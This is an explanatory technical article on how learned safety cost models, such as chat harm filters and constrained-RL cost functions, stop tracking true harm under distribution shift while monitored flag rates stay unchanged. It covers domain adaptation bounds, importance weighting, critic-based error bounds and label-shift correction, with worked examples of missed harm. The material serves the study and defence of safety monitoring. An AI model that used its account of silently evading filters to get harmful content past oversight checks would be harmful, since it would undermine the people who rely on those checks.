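# When learned safety cost functions stop tracking the constraint under distribution shift

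## Learned cost models and how they can fail silently

A learned safety cost function is a machine-learning model that scores how harmful or costly a behaviour is, so that engineers can hold the behaviour to a limit. Chat services use such models to filter out harmful messages, robotics researchers use them to train machines to avoid collisions, and hospitals use similar models to score patients' risk. The true cost, c*, is the real measure of harm, and developers use the cost model's prediction, ĉ, in its place. They train and test the model on one distribution of cases, the source, and then use it on another, the target. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. After a shift, the predicted cost can stay low while the true cost rises.

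Engineers settle for a predicted cost because the true cost is hard to write down and takes a lot of effort to observe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. Its task is easy to score by the time taken to reach the destination. A cost function for unsafe driving has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtakes and much else, and account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, which makes it slow to compute even in a simulator. The cost limit can be just as hard to specify. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) treats both the cost and the limit as unknown, since specifying them would mean anticipating every unsafe behaviour.

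### The constrained decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, and researchers who want the agent to stay safe usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step t the agent is in a state sₜ, and its policy π, the rule by which it chooses what to do, picks an action aₜ. The environment returns a reward r and a cost c*, then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's designers want to

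maximise E_π[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E_π[ Σ γᵗ c*(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Here E_π is the average over many runs of the policy, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and d is the cost limit. The goal is to earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost at or below d.

The limit d applies to an average. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a policy may therefore pass through states whose cost is far above the limit, provided it reaches them rarely enough. They call this a soft constraint. It becomes a hard constraint when d equals the lowest cost any run can have, usually zero.

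The same constraint can also be written using the occupancy measure ρ_π(s, a), which records how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted. The expected cost is then the sum of ρ_π(s, a) × c*(s, a) over all states and actions. A policy can therefore exceed its cost limit even when the cost function is correct, because a new environment leads it into costly states more often. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found this kind of gap with eight training algorithms on simulated diabetes patients. Policies that met their constraints on the training patients frequently violated safety requirements on patients whose bodies handled insulin differently.

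A learned cost adds a separate way to fail. When ĉ replaces c*, the constraint becomes E_π[ Σ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d. The reward and training algorithm stay the same, but any guarantee the algorithm provides now applies to ĉ rather than c*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) also learn the limit and fold it into the score, so the limit in their constraint becomes 0. They require the learned constraint to be functionally equivalent to the true one, which is difficult to achieve.

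### Where cost models come from

Most cost models for text are trained on human judgements. Annotators either label a single prompt or response as harmful or benign, which yields a harm model, or say which of two responses is worse. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models under a learned cost limit, uses both kinds of judgement. Comparisons are usually turned into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one item to another depends only on the difference between their costs. Adding 10 to every cost therefore leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. This means that comparisons alone determine the order of cases but not the absolute level of their costs. A limit such as d applies to that level, which the extra "safe" and "unsafe" labels help to set.

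For agents that act over many steps, an evaluator can instead judge a trajectory, a recorded sequence of states and actions. Chirra and colleagues cut each trajectory into segments and have the evaluator mark a segment unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe. Low and Kumar use only one label for a whole trajectory. In both cases, the model has to infer which step made the segment or trajectory unsafe.

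Without labels, developers may still have recordings of experts behaving safely. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the constraints from these recordings. If an expert keeps taking a detour even though the direct route would earn more reward, something on the direct route is presumably off limits. Liu and colleagues give the example of cars merging on a highway, where a short gap between cars is acceptable in good weather and slow, dense traffic but not in bad weather at high speed. A model trained only on driving in good weather has no data on the gap needed in rain.

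### Three kinds of shift

Here x is an input, such as a message or an X-ray, and y is its true class. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts shifts by which probabilities change between source and target and which stay fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, the input distribution P(x) changes, but the true cost of any given input does not, so P(y | x) stays the same. For example, Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. A model that had learned to recognise positive opinions in short tweets then had to classify longer ones, although the new length did not make any given opinion more or less positive. The danger is that the model will misjudge inputs that were rare in training, because it had few examples to learn from.

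Under **label shift**, the share of harmful cases, P(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within the harmful and benign classes, P(x | y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January the detector reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both months, but more patients have it. The real rate may well exceed 5%, because a model trained on few pneumonia cases tends to predict "healthy" in ambiguous cases. Label shift is not a kind of covariate shift, because P(y | x) changes. During an epidemic, the same cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia than it was in summer.

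**Concept shift** means that the same input now has a different true cost. González and colleagues mention a simple case in which a threshold moves, so some examples that used to count as positive no longer do. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examines a model made by the health-records company Epic. The current version of the model is trained on one published definition of sepsis. A hospital that uses another definition can give the same patient record a different true label.

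Real shifts mix these kinds, and Lipton and colleagues point out that correcting for a shift from unlabelled data requires some assumption about what stays fixed. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* that some shifts degrade a model and others do not, and that telling them apart without labels remains an open challenge.

### The error identity

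What separates a harmless shift from a harmful one is the effect on a single quantity. For any one input, the true cost equals the predicted cost plus whatever the prediction got wrong: c*(x) = ĉ(x) + [c*(x) − ĉ(x)]. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for any distribution q of inputs,

E_q[c*] = E_q[ĉ] + E_q[c* − ĉ].

Under the current distribution q, the true expected cost equals the predicted expected cost plus the expected error (true cost minus predicted cost). This holds for every model and every shift. For an agent, q is its occupancy measure, so changing the policy changes q.

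An operator can compute the predicted cost on live traffic at any time, since that takes only the inputs and the model, but measuring the model's error also requires the true cost. Developers estimate the error on labelled source data, and it may be different at the target. Covariate shift can move traffic towards inputs on which the model errs more. Label shift changes the balance between harmful cases, where the errors are misses, and benign cases, where they are false alarms. Concept shift changes c* itself. In hospitals, a single test figure can be a poor guide to a model's accuracy at other sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports accuracy between 0.82 and 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking of patients by risk, even though this version of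 Epic's model trains on local data.

The sign of the error matters as much as its size. If the average error is zero or negative, the model's predictions are on average at least as high as the true cost, so a predicted cost under the limit d guarantees a true cost under d. If the average error is positive, the true cost can exceed d by as much as the error.

Chirra and colleagues proved that if the evaluator's feedback covers every state, any policy that is safe by the idealised version of their learned cost is also safe by the true cost. Under a fixed policy, the learned cost exceeds the true cost by exactly the (discounted) frequency with which the policy visits safe states that the model treats as unsafe. The model makes this mistake about safe states that appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and it never treats an unsafe state as safe. The proof no longer applies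 when the environment takes the agent to states that the feedback didn't cover.

Li and colleagues measured how overestimating and underestimating cost each affect an agent in a simulated task where a robot must reach goals without hitting obstacles, with a cost limit of 20.

| Cost used in training | Return (task reward) | True cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Bradley-Terry cost model, which underestimates | 24.26 | 26.97 |
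| Cost model of Chirra and colleagues, which overestimates | 5.78 | 8.20 |

The robot with the underestimating model exceeded the limit by about a third. It also had the highest return in the comparison, so anyone judging by task performance alone would have picked the unsafe robot. Li and colleagues attribute the underestimate to the long tail of real costs. A robot that has hit one obstacle is likely to stay in trouble for a while, so a few runs have very high costs, and the Bradley-Terry model tends to produce a symmetric distribution that leaves this tail out. The robot with the overestimating model stayed far below the limit but achieved only about a quarter of the available return. In a harder task with a limit of 40, the corresponding robot ended with a negative return.

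Underestimating danger puts people at risk because the agent takes actions that are more dangerous than the cost model predicts, while overestimating it wastes capability because the agent avoids safe actions. A text filter makes the same two errors when it lets harmful messages through or blocks ordinary ones.

### Decoupling, loud and silent

Decoupling means that keeping the predicted cost under the limit no longer keeps the true cost under it. This happened to the robot with a true cost of 26.97, even though the cost predicted by its own model met the constraint. Its designers could tell because the simulator also computed the true cost. Outside a simulator, they would have had to rely on other signs.

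Some shifts do produce visible signs. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that when COVID-19 reached the hospitals, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The alert rate alone can't show whether the alerts had become less accurate or the remaining patients were sicker, but the increase gave the hospitals a reason to investigate.

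Now take a chat service whose harm model withholds every message it flags. At the source, 2% of messages are harmful. The model flags 90% of these, which is its catch rate, and it also flags 5% of benign messages. Then a new kind of harmful message spreads, in wording that the training data lacked. Harm rises to 4% of traffic and the catch rate falls to 47.5%, while the model still flags 5% of benign messages. For every 100,000 messages:

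| | Source | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Harmful and not flagged | 200 | 2,100 |
| Benign and flagged | 4,900 | 4,800 |
| All flagged messages | 6,700 | 6,700 |

The flag rate is 6.7% in both columns, but missed harm, the share of all traffic that is harmful and that the model does not flag, has risen from 0.2% to 2.1%. If the service's limit on missed harm lies between those figures, the service used to meet the limit and now exceeds it.

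The service withholds every message with a nonzero predicted cost, so the messages that get through have a predicted cost of zero both before and after the shift, and the error term in the identity is entirely missed harm. Averaging over all traffic would hide the missed harm because false alarms cancel misses. The average predicted harm rate is 6.7% in both periods, which is 4.7 points above the true rate of 2% before the shift and 2.7 points above the true rate of 4% after it, so the model looks overcautious on average. Checking the flagged messages by hand would not help either, because reviewers would find that 27% of them were harmful before the shift and 28% after it, which looks like a slight improvement.

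Decoupling is silent when the learned cost stops tracking the constraint but monitored quantities, such as flag rate or confidence, do not show it. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" when their inputs change. They also noted that any summary that maps many inputs to the same output can stay fixed while the inputs shift, though they guessed that this would be exceedingly unlikely unless an adversary arranged it. A flag rate is a very coarse summary of this kind.

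A near match to 6.7% is enough to hide the failure, though an exact match would be contrived. On 10,000 messages a day, chance alone moves the flag rate by about half a percentage point either way, so if 4% of messages are harmful, any catch rate from roughly 35% to 60% would look normal. Harmful messages also often come from an adversary who wants them to get through.

Whether a better monitor would help depends on what has changed. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a failure blind when every measurement in use looks, within some tolerance, as it does in a healthy system. The blindness is incidental if some other measurement of the available signals would reveal the failure, and structural if none would. The chat service's blindness may be incidental, since the wording of its messages has changed and a monitor that compares wording could detect that. Under concept shift, the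 blindness can be structural. The harm model is a fixed function of the message, so if the standard of harm changes but the distribution of messages does not, every statistic computed from the messages and the model stays the same, including the flag rate and the confidence scores. Only new labels from people who apply the current standard can then reveal the failure.

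## What domain adaptation bounds guarantee

Domain adaptation theory studies models trained on one distribution and used on another. Its theorems give upper bounds on a model's error on the target distribution, so they are the natural place to look for a guarantee that a cost model still works after a shift. The best-known bound, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), is the sum of three terms, and an operator without labels from the target can measure only two of them.

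### The bound and its proof

Let h be a classifier that marks each input harmful or benign, and let H be the class from which training selects it, for example all linear models on a given set of features. ε_S(h) is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong, and ε_T(h) is the same share at the target. ε_S(h, h′) is the share of source inputs on which two classifiers h and h′ disagree. The bound is

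ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

The HΔH-divergence, d_HΔH, is a distance between the source and target input distributions. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair in H. The remaining term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in H reaches, and h* is the classifier that reaches it.

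The proof relies on a triangle inequality. If h is wrong about an input, then either h* is also wrong about it, or h and h* disagree on it.

1. At the target, therefore, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*).
2. Moving from target to source changes how often h and h* disagree by at most half the divergence, so ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h, h*) + ½ d_HΔH.
3. At the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so ε_S(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

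Substituting each line into the one before gives ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), and the two errors of h* sum to λ.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that has no λ. It uses the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs, plus the average difference between the source's and the target's labels. The label difference is zero under covariate shift, but no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the largest change in probability over arbitrary sets. Considering only regions where two classifiers in H disagree makes the distance measurable but adds λ to the bound.

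### What unlabelled data can measure

Developers estimate the source error from labelled source data, but they need only unlabelled source and target inputs to estimate the divergence. They mark every source input 0 and every target input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. Half the divergence equals 1 minus the sum of the classifier's error rates on source and target inputs. It is 0.4 if both rates are 30%, and 0 if the best classifier does no better than guessing.

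The formula assumes the best separator among all regions where two members of H disagree, but finding it is computationally intractable for most classes. Practitioners instead train an ordinary classifier and hope it comes close. A poor separator leads them to underestimate the divergence, which is less safe than overestimating it. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two intermingled samples that a linear separator cannot tell apart but a nonlinear one separates fairly well.

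A richer class of separators needs more data. With m unlabelled inputs from each side, the bound includes a correction of 4√[(2V log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m], where δ is the permitted chance of failure and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the class can label in every possible way. A linear model on 100 features has V = 101. With 100,000 messages from each side and 99% confidence, the correction is 0.63, which adds 63 percentage points to the bound on the error rate. For a much larger class, the bound exceeds 100%, so it still holds but rules out no error rate.

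λ is out of reach for a different reason, which more data does not cure. It contains ε_T(h*), the error of h* against the target's true labels. Two targets can have exactly the same inputs and different labels, and then they have the same unlabelled data and different values of λ. Ben-David and colleagues simply assume that λ is small in the cases where adaptation is worth attempting.

### What the terms mean for a cost model

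The bound accounts for concept shift through λ. Suppose the messages reaching a chat service stay the same, but a new policy reverses the correct label of 3% of them. The divergence is zero, but any fixed classifier is wrong about each of those messages under one of the two policies. Its source and target errors therefore sum to at least 3%, and so λ is at least 3%. A small measured divergence therefore does not rule out decoupling.

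Covariate shift can also raise λ while the divergence stays small. Redko and colleagues retell an example in which inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains every second point, all with label 0, and the target contains the points in between, all with label 1. H is the class of thresholds, which assign label 1 to everything below some cutoff and label 0 to everything above it. The true label of each point never changes, and the divergence is close to zero because the points interleave so finely. A threshold that is perfect on the source still gets nearly every target point wrong. The text equivalent would be a harm model whose features are too coarse to distinguish the new wording from the old.

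A more basic problem for a harm model is that the bound concerns overall error. In the recurring example, the harm model's source error is 5.1% (200 misses and 4,900 false alarms per 100,000 messages), while a model that flags nothing has a source error of only 2%. The useless model is therefore better by the theorem's standard. It also keeps λ small, because its errors are 2% at the source and 4% at the target, so λ is at most 6% for any class that contains it, however the catch rate changes.

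Missed harm is part of overall error, so an upper bound on overall error also bounds missed harm. But this bound can never be lower than the source error of 5.1%, and only 4% of the target's messages are harmful. Even if the divergence and λ were both zero, the bound would still hold if the model missed every harmful message. After the shift, the actual overall error rises from 5.1% to 6.9%, while missed harm grows more than tenfold.

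A useful bound would cover harmful messages alone. Running the same proof on them gives

miss rate at target ≤ miss rate at source + ½ d⁺,

where the miss rate is 1 minus the catch rate and d⁺ is the HΔH-divergence between the source's harmful messages and the target's. λ drops out, because a classifier that flags everything misses nothing on either side. In the example the miss rate goes from 10% to 52.5%, so ½ d⁺ must be at least 0.425. If the service's limit on missed harm were 1% of traffic, then with 4% of traffic harmful it could tolerate a miss rate of 25%, and it would have to show that ½ d⁺ is no more than 0.15. (Under pure label shift d⁺ is zero and the catch rate carries over, which is what corrections for changed harm rates rely on.)

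Measuring d⁺ requires a representative sample of the target's harmful messages, and getting one requires labels. The flagged messages are a poor substitute. Suppose the old kinds of harm continue as before, with 2,000 messages and a 90% catch rate. The new kind then makes up the other 2,000 harmful messages, and the model catches 100 of them. Reviewers who confirm the flagged messages would collect 1,900 harmful ones, about 95% of them the old kinds, although half of all harmful messages are the new kind.

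Some cost models predict an amount rather than a label. For these, Redko and colleagues give a version of the bound that holds for any bounded, symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, including the absolute error |c* − ĉ|. If B is an upper bound on the average absolute error at the target, the error identity gives E_T[c*] ≤ E_T[ĉ] + B, so keeping the average predicted cost at or below d − B keeps the average true cost within the cost limit d. However, B still contains a term like λ, and it can be large for a model that is merely overcautious, because a symmetric loss penalises overestimates as much as underestimates.

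### Reweighting the source data

Covariate shift allows a more direct route to missed harm. Since it leaves true labels unchanged, labelled source data can stand in for target data once each example counts in proportion to how common it is at the target. The density ratio w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x) supplies the proportion. For any quantity ℓ(x), such as 1 for a harmful unflagged message and 0 for everything else,

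E_T[ℓ(x)] = Σ p_T(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p_S(x) w(x) ℓ(x) = E_S[w(x) ℓ(x)].

This method is called importance weighting. The separator described earlier can also estimate the ratio w. If it is well calibrated and was trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs, then w = s / (1 − s), where s is the probability it gives that an input is from the target.

The weighted average can have high variance. With n labelled examples and an ℓ between 0 and 1, its variance is at most E_S[w²] / n, and E_S[w²] grows quickly when some inputs are much more common at the target. (E_S[w²] equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, which also appears in bounds for changing policies.) Suppose the new kind of harmful message had already existed at the source at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and is now 2% of traffic, so each example has a weight of 2,000. A labelled source sample of 100,000 messages would contain about one.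 There is a 39% chance that it would contain none that the model misses, in which case the estimate of missed harm would be about 0.2%. Each missed message of this kind in the sample adds 2 percentage points. The estimate averages 2.1%, which is correct, but its standard error is 1.9 points.

If the source contained none of these messages, importance weighting would fail because the ratio would require dividing by zero. The weighted average would cover only the kinds of message in the source and come out at 0.2%, ten times too low. A larger source sample would reduce the estimate's variance but not this error. Exact weights average 1 over the source when the source covers the target, but here they would average 0.98, because the source has no messages like 2% of the target's traffic. An operator who noticed this could assume the worst about that 2% and report an upper bound of 2.2%, which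 is correct and close to the truth. But people often rescale estimated weights to average 1, which hides the shortfall.

Developers also use the weights to retrain a model, with mixed results. In an example from Redko and colleagues, the source is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1 and the target lies entirely in the top tenth. The true label is 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9, and the model must again be a threshold. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7, which misclassifies the whole target. With weights, training gives a threshold of 1, which classifies the whole target correctly. In a companion example, where the target's labels differ from the source's, the weighted model's error tends to 100% while the unweighted model's tends to zero.

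### Impossibility without target labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions an algorithm needs to avoid these problems using labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, as the HΔH bound already shows, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. Covariate shift with only one of the two is not enough. With covariate shift and a small divergence, for every algorithm and every sample size, some true labelling makes the algorithm wrong on at least half of the target with probability at least one half.

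Two possible worlds show why. A new phrase spreads through the chat service. In one world it is code for arranging drug sales, and in the other it is a joke from a television programme. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both worlds, so any algorithm flags the same messages in both. It therefore misclassifies each message with the phrase in exactly one of the two worlds, so its two error rates on those messages sum to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. An algorithm that only estimates missed harm has the same problem, since it must report the same figure in both worlds.

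Domain adaptation can require an impractical number of examples even under strong assumptions. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner considered a target where every input has the same label, so a single labelled target example would reveal the label of every input. They also assumed zero divergence and that every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target. Without that one label, an algorithm needs at least √[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) N] examples from the source and target combined to reach error ε with failure probability δ, where N is the number of possible inputs. If the inputs are 20-word messages drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, N is 10⁸⁰. For an error of 10% and a failure probability of 10%, the formula then gives about 8 × 10³⁹ messages. The square root arises as in the birthday problem, because the algorithm has to wait until some input appears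 in both samples.

These are worst cases over all labellings, whereas in language, similar messages usually have similar meanings. Ben-David and Urner account for this by assuming that the label cannot change too abruptly between nearby inputs, and the number of examples then grows exponentially with the number of features instead. They also show that when the classes are well separated and the source covers the target, learning with plenty of unlabelled target data needs only the ordinary amount of labelled source data.

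### Representations made to look alike

The HΔH bound led to a popular method that trains the model to reduce the divergence, since it can be measured. A network converts each input into an internal representation, and training adjusts the conversion until a separator can no longer distinguish source from target. A classifier learns the source labels from this representation. Training reduces both source error and divergence but does not monitor λ.

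*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of how aligning two domains can go wrong. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 if they exceed −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 if they are below 1½. The rule "label 1 between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both, so λ is 0. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 spreads both evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which brings the divergence between them to zero. But label 1 is now the upper half of the interval for the source and the lower half for the target, so every classifier's source and target errors sum to 1, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

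They also proved that some damage is unavoidable when the share of each label differs. With d_JS the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ [d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations)]²,

whenever the labels are further apart than the representations. For harm rates of 2% and 4% and a perfect alignment, this comes to only 0.13%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight, and for two classes a simpler argument does better. If the representations have the same distribution on both sides, so do the model's outputs, and the model flags the same share of traffic on both. An error rate is at least the difference between the flag rate and the harm rate. The two errors therefore sum to at least 2%, the difference between the harm rates. Had the developers trained on a set that was half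 harmful, the sum would be at least 46% (the Jensen-Shannon formula gives 11%).

A harm model on a perfectly aligned representation has the same flag rate at the target as at the source, however much harm there is, so monitoring the flag rate can't reveal a change in harm. In the recurring example, a coincidental match between the two rates hid the failure, and perfect alignment would guarantee that match.

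Zhao and colleagues then trained an aligning network on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits. The proportion of each digit differed between collections. In four transfers between collections, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. A developer with no target labels would have seen only the improvement. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), a follow-up, calls such algorithms "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ.

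### Disagreement discrepancy

The HΔH bound is loose partly because it covers every classifier in H at once, while an operator cares about the one in use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, hold that classifier fixed. They define the disagreement discrepancy between the model h and any other classifier h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = ε_T(h, h′) − ε_S(h, h′),

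the amount by which the two disagree more at the target than at the source. If h′ is the true labelling y*, then Δ is exactly the increase in the model's error, so ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h, y*). Nobody knows y* at the target. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with h as much as possible on source inputs and disagrees as much as possible on target inputs. They assume that the truth is no worse for h than this critic is: Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, critic). The target error is then at most the source error plus the critic's discrepancy, plus a sampling correction. For 100,000 inputs from each side and 99% confidence the correction is 1.1 percentage points, against 63 for the HΔH bound with a linear model.

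They tested this on 11 image datasets with several training methods, some of which use the adversarial alignment of representations described above. A bound holds when the true error does not exceed it.

| Method | Average gap to true accuracy, no alignment | Held, no alignment | Held, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimator based on confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Critic using all of the model's features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
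| Critic using only the model's class scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Class scores, without the sampling correction | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

The earlier estimator was too optimistic in 70% of cases, although an estimator designed to predict accuracy rather than bound error would be expected to err in each direction about equally often. The critic with all features never overestimated accuracy, but it underestimated it by 28 points on average. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures under alignment, because when a representation makes source and target indistinguishable, the critic cannot disagree on one without also disagreeing on the other.

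Trust in the bound depends on the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling terms, so assuming it is as strong as assuming the bound. They offer a partial check that needs no target labels. The critic reaches its maximum agreement on the source very quickly in training when it has enough features to work with, and learns slowly when it has too few. A score based on this correlates with how tight the bound is, though they call it "by no means perfect".

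They defend the assumption mainly by arguing that the true labelling is not chosen to make the model fail. This is reasonable for photographs but much less so for a harm filter, because people look for harmful messages that the filter lets through. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, ran a test closer to that situation, altering up to half of the target images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. They conclude that the assumptions behind such bounds may not always hold in practice.

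Marchant and colleagues' main contribution is a new loss for training the critic. Disagreement is a yes-or-no count, which gradient methods cannot optimise directly, so developers substitute a smooth loss. Marchant and colleagues proved that with more than two classes, the earlier losses can miss the critic with the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Training with their loss gave a larger discrepancy than the earlier losses in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With two classes the old and new losses are equivalent, so a harm model that only separates harmful from benign gains nothing. With either loss, the bound failed more often than it should at small values of δ, which a safety case would use. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they had left out the models with aligned representations, and Marchant and colleagues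 included some in their replication.

Another successor, *ODD* (2025), makes the bound less pessimistic. The original critic can disagree with the model even on target inputs that resemble the source, where the source labels are good evidence that the model is right. *ODD* discourages disagreement only where source and target overlap. On synthetic two-dimensional data, this gave tighter bounds when the overlap was large.

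These experiments all measure overall error on images or synthetic points, but the same argument applies to missed harm. The relevant disagreements are the messages that the model passes and the critic would flag. If the true labels produce no larger an increase in disagreement from source to target than the critic does, missed harm at the target is at most missed harm at the source plus the critic's increase. In the recurring example, a critic that flags the new wording would find 1,900 such messages per 100,000, raising the bound from 0.2% to at least 2.1%, the true rate of missed harm. The critic could also flag anything else that is new. If 5% of traffic were harmless talk about a football tournament that began after training, the bound would rise by nearly 5 more percentage points. Reviewers would have to label a sample of the disputed messages to find out which were harmful.

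## When harm becomes more or less common: label-shift methods

Under pure label shift, only the share of harmful messages changes, so the harm model keeps its catch rate and its false-alarm rate (the share of benign messages it flags). An operator who knows both rates can work out the current share of harmful messages from the flag rate, without any labels from the target data.

### When the assumption is plausible

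Label shift fits best where the true class causes the features, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. Wu and Resnick (2024) contrast this with cases where the features cause the class in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*. They tentatively place toxic comments in the second group, because readers judge a comment toxic by its words.

Both situations occur with harm models. A fraudster decides to run a scam and then writes the message, so label shift describes the change well if the same fraudsters send three times as many copies of the same messages, but poorly if they also rewrite the messages to get past the filter.

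The assumption can fail even when no new kinds of harmful message appear. Suppose that 80% of a service's harmful messages are scams and 20% are veiled threats. The model catches 95% of the scams and 70% of the threats, so it catches 90% of harmful messages overall. If only the threats become more common, raising harm from 2% to 5% of traffic, the overall catch rate drops to 78%, even though the threats look the same as before.

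Error rates can also change when the system under review changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade other models' answers to biology questions. When Mistral Large graded answers from Qwen 2.5, it accepted correct ones 38 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For answers from Gemma 3, the gap was only 9 points. A harm model that screens a chatbot's responses could have the same problem when the developer replaces the chatbot.

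### Black Box Shift Estimation

Lipton and colleagues call their method Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE) because it uses only a model's outputs and needs no access to its workings. It starts from a confusion matrix, which records how often each output occurs together with each true label in the source data. For the chat service in the recurring example, the matrix is:

| Share of source messages | Harmful | Benign |
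|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Not flagged | 0.2% | 93.1% |

Next, the operator records the flag rate on unlabelled target data. Suppose harm has risen to 5% of traffic and nothing else has changed. The model flags 90% of the harmful messages and 5% of the benign ones, so the flag rate is 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25%.

The last step is to find two weights, w₁ for harmful messages and w₀ for benign ones, that turn the source's outputs into the target's. Each weight is the class's share at the target divided by its share at the source:

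1.8 w₁ + 4.9 w₀ = 9.25
0.2 w₁ + 93.1 w₀ = 90.75

The solution is w₁ = 2.5 and w₀ ≈ 0.97. The new harm rate is 2.5 × 2% = 5%, which is correct, and since the model still misses a tenth of harmful messages, missed harm is 0.5% of traffic. With only two classes, the system reduces to one formula:

harm rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 5%.

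Epidemiologists have used this formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct disease rates for test errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Besides label shift, BBSE requires that every class in the target also occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible. For a harm model, invertibility means that the catch rate must differ from the false-alarm rate. The model can otherwise be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated.

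Under these conditions, the harm rate changes if and only if the flag rate does, so a statistical test for a change in the flag rate also tests for label shift. A rise from 6.7% to 9.25% over 10,000 messages is about ten standard errors. Lipton and colleagues tested this approach on images of handwritten digits by removing some of the 5s from the training data. When half were removed, a test on the classifier's outputs detected the change more reliably than a leading test on the images themselves. The guarantee holds only under label shift. In the earlier case where the flag rate stayed at 6.7%, BBSE would estimate the harm rate at 2% when it was really 4%.

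### Acting on the new rate

Lipton and colleagues use the weights to retrain the model, with each harmful source example counting 2.5 times and each benign one 0.97 times. They set any negative weight to zero. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, avoid retraining, since importance weights often have less effect on deep networks than theory suggests. They correct the predicted probabilities instead, using Bayes' rule. If the model gives a message probability p of being harmful, the corrected probability is

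w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

In the example, this multiplies the odds of harm by 2.5 / 0.97, or about 2.6. A message that had a 4.1% chance of being harmful at the source now has a 10% chance. A service that withholds any message with at least a 10% chance of harm should therefore lower the threshold on the model's original score from 10% to 4.1%, which will catch more harmful messages but also raise more false alarms.

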